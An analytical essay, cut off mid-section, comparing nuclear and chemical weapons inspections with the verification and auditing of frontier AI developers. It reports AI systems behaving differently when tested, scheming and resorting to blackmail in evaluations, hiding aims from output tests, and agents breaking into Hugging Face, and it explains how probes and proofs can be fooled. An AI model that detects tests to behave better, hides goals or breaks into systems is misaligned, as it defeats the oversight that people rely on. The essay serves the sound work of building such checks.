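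At large reprocessing plants, inspectors therefore do more than check the accounts. They compare the pipework with the design during construction, before radiation makes parts of the plant inaccessible. While the plant runs, they stay on site, take samples to a laboratory there, and install their own sensors on the tanks and their own radiation detectors at the exits. These measures help them try to detect material as it is being removed, which doesn't require knowing the total to within 8 kg.

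Operators can also borrow material from another plant for an inspection, so inspectors may visit both plants at the same time. Operators can replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, so inspectors measure radiation as well as counting the assemblies.

### Iraq and North Korea

All of this concerns declared material. The agency distinguishes between a declaration's correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and its completeness (whether the state declared everything it should have).

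Iraq had a comprehensive agreement in the 1980s. Inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. The inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, mainly with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had never entered because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

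The agency's accountants could not have found this, because all the declared fuel was present. A defector told American officials about the hidden equipment. Uranium traces on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha reportedly gave another clue. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries driving calutron parts out of an army base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel and make one bomb, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed.

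North Korea's declaration failed in a different way. In May 1992 it reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant. The samples let them date the work, because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years, and chemists remove the americium when they separate plutonium. If $r$ is the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation is approximately

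$$t = \frac{14.35}{\ln 2}\,\ln(1+r).$$

If a sample contains 5 per cent as much americium-241 as plutonium-241, the plutonium was separated about one year earlier. A ratio of 10 per cent means about two years, and 16 per cent about three. The samples gave several dates, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once. The waste also didn't match the plutonium it was supposed to have come from.

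So the declaration was incorrect and very probably incomplete, but the inspectors could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites near the plant that seemed to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993 the agency used its existing power under the safeguards agreement to demand a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It expelled the last inspectors in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return there "if and when requested" among its aims.

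Inspectors did better in North Korea than in Iraq partly because North Korea's undeclared work had left residue in a building they could enter. Iraq's enrichment had mostly happened in places where inspectors had no routine access, and before 1991 they did not take samples of such residue anyway.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The agency responded in 1993 with a reform called Programme 93+2, meant to let it check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could introduce some measures under its existing powers, such as taking environmental samples wherever inspectors already had access. Others required each state's consent, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol.

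A state that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places outside the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice, but at as little as two hours' notice for other buildings on a site they are already visiting. A government hiding an enrichment plant now has to keep its account consistent with what inspectors could find in mines, workshops, customs records and other buildings.

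Inspectors still cannot search a country at will. They need a reason to ask for access to most places, the state can screen off sensitive areas, and they have to know roughly where to look. No state has to accept the protocol. The IAEA reports that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force in 2024. For 75 of those 137, the agency reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) explains that for another 61, the agency was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared and could vouch only for what they had declared.

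The broader conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. The agency draws it when it has found no indication of undeclared material or activities, so it is only as good as the search. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret programme, and the agency would find it half the time. A clean result lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5\%.$$

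If the agency would find undeclared activity nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance that such activity exists to about 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rate. The agency promises "credible" assurance and acknowledges that absolute assurance isn't possible.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections. A joint OPCW-UN mission had shipped all of it abroad by June 2014. An American ship's crew neutralised much of it at sea, and plants in four countries destroyed the rest.

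That was real disarmament, but only of what Syria had declared. An OPCW team began examining the declaration in 2014 and over the next decade raised 26 issues with it and settled seven. Syria kept amending its account. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, almost three years after the last declared chemicals left the country. Syria denied this. The OPCW had good grounds to think the declaration was incomplete but could not search the country for the rest.

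It got the chance after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors in. Assad's government had declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 a team visited some of the suspected sites and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's mission to the OPCW, as reported in عرب 48's *سورية* (2026), counted 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta. It also announced the arrest of 18 people connected with the programme, including senior officers and former scientists.

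Syria was working with inspectors to destroy the weapons by September (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*). In late November the head of the OPCW praised its cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Both reports come from the Syrian state news agency, and the new government has an obvious interest in exposing the old one. But the OPCW itself reported the finds in May, and its inspectors checked the munitions before Syria moved them to storage.

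The treaty and the OPCW's technical methods were much the same in 2026 as in 2016, but by 2026 the host government wanted the weapons found and had arrested people who might know where they were. The search is not over. Inspectors have visited only some of the suspected sites, and a site without weapons today may have held them in 2013.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran moved in the opposite direction. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified, and stopped providing early designs of new plants. Inspectors could still check declared material, but they had lost most of their means of looking for undeclared material or activities.

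The second loss came with the war. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, the United States joined later that month, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned in the autumn under an agreement made in Cairo, visiting many of the undamaged plants but none of the bombed ones. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. New American and Israeli attacks began in February 2026.

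The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board in June, sets out what it could no longer establish. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. In the months before the report, inspectors had been able to visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Its last estimate, for the day the bombing began, included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At that level the stock contains up to

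$$440.9 \times 0.6 \approx 265 \text{ kg}$$

of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities of 25 kg, although Iran would probably want to enrich it further before making a weapon. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month. By November 2026 they had not verified it for 17 months.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing started that day and they have never seen the plant. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel complex, but that nobody has confirmed the location. The agency has seen vehicles come and go at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, but cannot tell from the images what the vehicles carry.

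Iran is still bound by its safeguards agreement, which the agency maintains it cannot suspend under any circumstances. Iran replied in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too, because an inspection report would show an attacker where the uranium is. But a government that had diverted the uranium to a weapon would also refuse inspectors and could give the same reason, so outsiders can infer very little from the refusal.

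In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the council is unlikely to do much, because Russia and China can veto any action. Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month but visited no other site. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, though this is not a finding that it had. The agency also suggested "incremental steps" back to inspections. The verification gap has widened to cover almost the whole declared programme, although the written rules have not changed.

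### Searching for undeclared activity

A state that wants to cheat can choose where to do it. If inspectors would catch a diversion from a declared plant with probability $p_d$ and a secret plant with probability $p_s$, a state that knows both figures takes the safer route, and the chance of catching it is

$$\min(p_d,\,p_s).$$

With $p_d$ at 90 per cent and $p_s$ at 20 per cent, the answer is 20 per cent. Better accounting could raise $p_d$ to 99 per cent without changing the answer.

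Checks on declared plants do help indirectly, because a state that cannot steal from them has to build its own secret supply chain, with uranium ore, a conversion plant, an enrichment plant and workshops. If such a chain has five steps and outsiders have an independent 20 per cent chance of discovering each, they will discover at least one with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 per cent. The 20 per cent can't be taken for granted, since Iraq made considerable progress on a secret nuclear programme before 1991 without the agency noticing. Someone has to look for each step using methods that do not depend on the state's list.

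Environmental sampling is the most powerful of these methods once inspectors are in the right place. A cloth wiped along a wall can pick up uranium particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and a laboratory can measure how enriched they are. But the particles may have an innocent origin. Inspectors who found highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003 later concluded that most of it had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

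Satellite images help inspectors decide where to ask for access, but they cannot show what is under a roof or in a tunnel. Trade data can reveal purchases that make no sense for the declared programme, and under the protocol the agency can ask an importing state to confirm what an exporter has reported. This works badly against smugglers such as the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had centrifuge parts made in a Malaysian factory and shipped them through Dubai.

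Foreign intelligence services and informants often provide the best clues to a hidden site, as the defector did in Iraq. (Regulators who receive incident reports from AI developers may depend on informants even more, since an unreported incident may leave no trace outside the company.) But the people who offer such information usually want something, so inspectors have to be able to check what they are told. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared the letterheads, signatures and names of officials with genuine ones and told the Security Council that the documents were fake.

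## What evaluators can learn from the access they are given

Evaluators of AI models usually have access to the model from the start because the developer has invited them to test it, whereas nuclear inspectors who suspect a secret plant have to find it first. What the evaluators can conclude depends on how much the developer lets them see beyond the model itself.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs, as a customer does, can ask for help in many ways, and one answer with working instructions refutes the claim. If the developer also shares documents, the evaluator can check how its staff tested the model and whether their tests could have caught the problem. Partial access to the internals lets the evaluator examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, which may show that it has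 knowledge its answers leave out. An evaluator with all the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can train the model to stop refusing and see what it does then. None of this reveals whether the company runs another version of the model, without safeguards, for its own staff. To check that, the evaluator needs access to the company's records and employees, and perhaps its premises.

### The access that rules assume

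*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares the access that AI rules assume with the access that outsiders have. Its five-step scale, credited to Casper and colleagues, runs from outputs through documents, partial internals and full internals to the position of a state agency with its own legal powers. For each law or guideline $i$, $A_i$ is the access that its accepted evidence assumes, and $V_i$ is the access that independent verifiers can get. The paper calls the interval $[V_i, A_i]$ the audit gap. This is only part of the verification gap, since a verifier with enough access may still lack staff or time.

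A rule is green if $V_i \ge A_i$. It is amber if supervised access in a secure setting could close the shortfall, and red if closing it would take access that nobody yet provides at scale. For every rule, they set $V_i to the deepest access that the UK's AI Security Institute and three research groups, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Their main cases are seven rules.

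| Rule | Access assumed | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Outputs and documents | Amber |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Outputs and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Outputs | Green and amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Outputs and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Outputs and documents | Amber |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Outputs | Amber |
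| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | Outputs | Amber |

Seth and Sankarapu's full inventory has 21 rows. Sixteen are amber, three are red, Singapore's is split, and a UN resolution has no colour. They mention four red rows in their text, apparently counting one bill twice. They conclude that no rule matches the access verifiers have across everything the rule covers.

The colours don't follow from the definition, though. The Council of Europe's convention is amber, but it assumes access to outputs, which verifiers have, so it should be green. California's law and Article 55 assume the same access and get different colours. The worked example for California explains why. Seth and Sankarapu rate the access needed to confirm the safety properties they think the law presupposes, such as the absence of hidden objectives, rather than the access needed to check the evidence it accepts. The former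 may well be more important to measure, but the law requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and doesn't require them to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. On a narrower reading, the law would get a better colour.

The paper acknowledges much of this. It states that the coding is partly normative and that only four of the 21 rows were checked against the primary text. One of the four was California's law, which the paper describes as having no civil penalties, although the law allows up to $1 million per violation. The conclusion held when the five most doubtful amber rows were given other colours, but this was nearly guaranteed. If every rule implicitly claims that some hidden property is absent, and no outsider has the access to confirm an absence, then every rule has a gap.

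### Why tests show presence better than absence

Seth and Sankarapu accept that output tests can show that a model has an ability or measure a bias. But a model that hides an aim during testing produces the same outputs as a model without that aim, so an evaluator who sees only the outputs cannot tell them apart.

Even without concealment, clean results support less than they seem to. Suppose a model fails in a fraction $p$ of uses. The chance that 300 independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

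$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after $n$ clean tests the upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. After 300 clean tests the bound is about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about three million clean tests.

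The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the evaluator notices every failure. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 300. Somebody trying to misuse the model will keep asking until something works, so an average failure rate understates that person's chance of success.

The bound fails altogether if the system behaves differently when someone tests it. Say that a model recognises a test with probability $r$ and then never fails, while in real use it fails at rate $p$. Its failure rate in tests is only $(1-r)p$, so 300 clean tests imply

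$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{300\,(1-r)}.$$

If the model recognises nine tests out of ten, the bound rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If it recognises 99 out of 100, the bound is 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. The evaluator usually doesn't know $r$, the share of tests the model recognises.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that used the steering, the speed, the running time and the air pressure to infer when the car was on a laboratory test stand. The software then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and they passed official tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and published their findings in 2014. Volkswagen admitted to the software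 in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next year's models.

The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars never saw the software. They only needed a test that the car could not distinguish from an ordinary drive. Such a test is harder to build for a language model, because an invented scenario tends to contain small signs that it isn't real. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their software to detect tests deliberately, whereas a model may learn to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it, so an honest developer could unknowingly report a misleading result.

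Current models can often tell when they are in a test. Seth and Sankarapu cite 2025 experiments in which Lynch and colleagues gave models from several developers a reason to act against their employer, and found that the models distinguished between test and real settings. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and raised the model's possible awareness of being tested as a weakness in the evidence. These findings make it unsafe to assume that $r$ is zero, though neither shows that a model that passed its tests was hiding anything.

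Even when a test elicits a behaviour, it may not show what a model tends to do. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not give it. The Institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In the best-known case, models resorted to blackmail after researchers had deliberately closed off their other options. This showed that the models could resort to blackmail, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

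### What access to internals adds

A model whose answers hide something may still carry traces of it in the numbers it computes to produce them. The simplest tool for finding such traces is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict from those numbers whether, for example, an answer is deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu report experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

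Hidden misbehaviour may be rare, in which case even an impressively accurate probe would raise mostly false alarms. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers raises about 10,000 false alarms. Someone then has to investigate every alarm, although only about one in a hundred is real.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer supports a specific claim about its model with three kinds of evidence from the model's internals. If the claim is that the model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, the evidence would be a probe that detects such requests, an experiment that disables parts of the model to find which ones the refusals depend on, and a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three in a secure environment, against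 thresholds set in advance, and publish the result even if the attempt failed. They think probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full set is not feasible for the largest models.

A developer could train a model so that its internals satisfy the probe without affecting how it behaves in use. Seth and Sankarapu concede this but argue that three kinds of evidence are harder to fake together than one. Their fallback proposal, that governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate if the trial fails, is more convincing.

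### Levels of assurance and what they cost

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, focus on the whole company more than on a single model. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, the public version of a model may refuse dangerous requests while the company's own researchers use a version that doesn't. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit has ruled out.

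| Level | Access and time | What auditors take on trust | What they can miss | Rough cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, a few documents; weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | 300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Partial internals, safety documents, logs, interviews; months | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | 1 million or more |
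| 3, high | Full internals, any system or decision, constant monitoring; years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections; continuous | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

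Brundage and colleagues report "very high uncertainty" about the costs. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They borrow the standard for level 4 from arms control because they expect the United States and China might one day need that level to check each other.

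Audits at levels 1 and 2 can uncover mistakes and sloppiness, but they depend on the company being basically honest. In nuclear safeguards terms, auditors at these levels mostly check whether a declaration is correct, and they have a serious chance of finding out whether it is complete only at level 3. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. They also know better than most people what auditors currently get to see.

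### Access and time in 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning they write out before they answer. The assessment covered one month. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had not made it redact anything important to its conclusions.

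Evaluators can sometimes expose a bad argument from documents alone. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. The review showed that the case for low risk was weak, but not that the risk was high.

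Outsiders who have only public documents can verify much less. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to verify 61 claims published by 12 model makers, using the material released with each claim. He could directly verify about 13 of them (21 per cent). A reviewer who sees the confidential version can at least tell the public what kind of information is missing. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

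What evaluators can learn depends as much on how much time they get as on how deep their access is. METR lists a project in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's most serious incident of the year came in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated it had less time, at first two days on site and six in the end. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

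Evaluators are also cautious about what they could learn from more access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under human control, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem is getting worse as researchers move from single models to groups of agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation.

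### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. These "embedded" evaluators would follow a model through training and could talk to the people building it, instead of receiving the finished model a few weeks before release.

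The arguments that followed were largely about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. Both companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. But the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, are often the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

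Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Faculty, also drew criticism. Faculty is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

Anthropic then came fairly close to its pledge with METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had moved in and had desks, company equipment and about the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists what they can't see, including customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and, in general, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly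 that it thinks a redaction is excessive, without revealing the content. Newer evaluators have less freedom, because Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports, as it told Reuters.

OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, divides the work among four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

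- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
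- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more of a consultant than an auditor.

The assessors get deep access to a narrow area, which may include source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the task. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo has six people on the project for four months. He welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

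The rules about talking to staff are the weakest part of the arrangement. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, adds that assessors cannot read the company's internal chat. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

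An approved list of staff resembles a list of declared nuclear sites. It works well for questions the company expects, but an employee who isn't on it could report something the company is hiding only with the company's knowledge. Both programmes are probably better than level 2 in some respects, but the companies entered into them voluntarily, and neither gives outsiders the authority to examine anything they like, which Brundage and colleagues require for level 3.

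### Proofs that certify the wrong thing

Some researchers hope that mathematics can replace part of this negotiation. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that can certify which program ran there. A developer could use such tools to prove that its model passed a safety test while keeping the weights secret.

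*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that these methods can undermine accountability. Designers have to make simplifying assumptions to turn a question about a company's conduct into a computation, and the paper argues that these assumptions contain systematic fallacies. A dishonest developer can exploit the resulting loopholes and gain the public's trust with a proof that may be mathematically flawless.

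People who build cryptographic and hardware tools for verifying AI acknowledge some of the tools' limits. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that a zero-knowledge proof covers a fixed piece of code but does not show that the running system uses that code. A developer could therefore prove a good score for one model and serve customers another. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) adds that a chip can certify that a program ran, but not that the program does what its documentation says, because such a property is hard to express as arithmetic.

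Both works suggest repairs. The survey proposes that an auditor inspect the code and attach the verdict to its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip then certifies that code with this fingerprint is running, so customers can rely on the audit without seeing the code. *Agentic Witnessing* puts an AI auditor inside the sealed environment, where it examines the private material on the verifier's behalf and keeps a log that nobody can later deny. Verification then depends on the AI auditor's judgment, which the Hugging Face inquiry gives some reason to treat with caution.

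The best reply to Paris and colleagues is to use proofs within a wider audit. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare statistical signatures of the model they tested and the model customers get, which deals with the substitution trick. They also want auditors to interview staff and read the records of release decisions. At level 4, where auditors rely most on cryptography, they would also inspect premises without notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and try to defeat the verification tools. Paris and colleagues also call for non-technical checks alongside technical ones, so the disagreement is smaller than their title suggests. A proof that customers are using the model auditors tested is useful, but somebody who knows the company still has to decide whether it was the right model to test.

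## Counting chips and computing power

Evaluators based at an AI company can test the models it shows them, but not a model it trained elsewhere and never mentioned. Counting the chips that could have trained such a model helps them judge whether it could exist. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Only a few companies design and make the best chips, and most of these chips are kept in large data centres that use a great deal of power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the other inputs are harder to account for, because electricity has too many other uses and code and data take up almost no space.

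A model's training compute does not show what the model does. Two models trained with 10^26 operations may differ completely in the information they can give about pathogens and in what they refuse to explain. In a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could prove a model stayed under a compute limit without anyone knowing whether the limit prevents the harm in question. A training threshold also does not restrict the use of a model that already exists. Running a finished model for a few users takes far fewer chips than training it, and Baker and colleagues concede that even this limited use may be dangerous. A threshold is therefore best used to decide which developers to examine.

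### Compute accounting

Under the RAND proposal, owners of large clusters would declare which chips they have and what they used them for. A verifier would then try to establish four things:

- The declared work is the work the chips really did.
- That work complied with the rule.
- The declared data centres did no other large job.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of scattered chips that work as one.

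If all four are true, nobody can have broken the rule on a large scale, which here means with thousands of high-end chips over several months.

The verifier first has to locate the chips. Inspectors could follow a random sample from the factory to the scrapyard and check at each stage who has each chip. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips, picked at random by serial number, the chance that at least one is missing is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 per cent. Chips sold before tracking began are harder to locate, because inspectors would have to trace their owners.

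Next, the verifier accounts for the chips' time. If a declared job should have taken 80 days and the company says it took 100, either its engineers were inefficient or the chips did something else for 20 days. Power meters give a second clue, since extra work uses extra electricity.

The verifier can check that a declared training run happened by repeating parts of it. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training. The verifier picks two consecutive snapshots, runs the declared code on the declared data starting from the first, and checks whether the result is close to the second. A dishonest developer might construct data that makes a fake run look real, so the verifier needs further tests to detect this. Once satisfied that the model is the one declared, the verifier can evaluate it against the rule.

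Hidden data centres are the hardest to account for. Satellites may spot a large data centre, but not one underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips from the point of manufacture to searching for secret sites. The chip supply chain is narrow, and a chip cannot end up at a secret site if inspectors always know where it is.

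As with nuclear plants, a cheater will target the weakest check. It could also split a forbidden job between unaccounted-for time at declared sites and a hidden site, so that neither half looks large. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check's limit at half the overall limit.

### Six layers of verification

Each of these jobs can be done in several ways, which Baker and colleagues group into six "layers". They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so using several together would provide backup.

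| Layer | What it could catch | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips, which sign a record of what they ran | False or missing records of work, perhaps even small jobs | Basic versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and so on, plus repeated training segments | Large undeclared jobs at known sites | Needs new methods and perhaps millions of sensors |
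| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows about and reports | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that contradict each other | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations, without the other side's consent | In use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The claim that each layer could work alone needs a qualification, because a network tap or a power meter cannot detect a data centre where nobody has installed one. The two layers that use such devices cover hidden sites only because the paper adds another method to each, either following chips from the factory or sealing servers so that they will not run forbidden work. Sealing servers also depends on somebody first finding the factories and perhaps the older clusters. A state that got a large stock of chips past the first count could defeat several layers at once.

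Security features in the chips would reveal the most, because every other method infers from outside what a chip is doing. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology, and engineers often cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

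The methods that rely on people are cheaper. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is about 94 per cent. If the violator tells only 20 trusted people, the chance falls to 18 per cent. As AI takes over more of the engineering, 20 people may be able to do more of the work.

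Harack and colleagues consider people-based methods too unreliable to be the main support of an agreement. Baker and colleagues count three of these methods as full layers but admit that nobody knows how well they work. They differ mainly in emphasis, since both groups want people-based methods used alongside technical ones.

### What is ready, and what it would reveal

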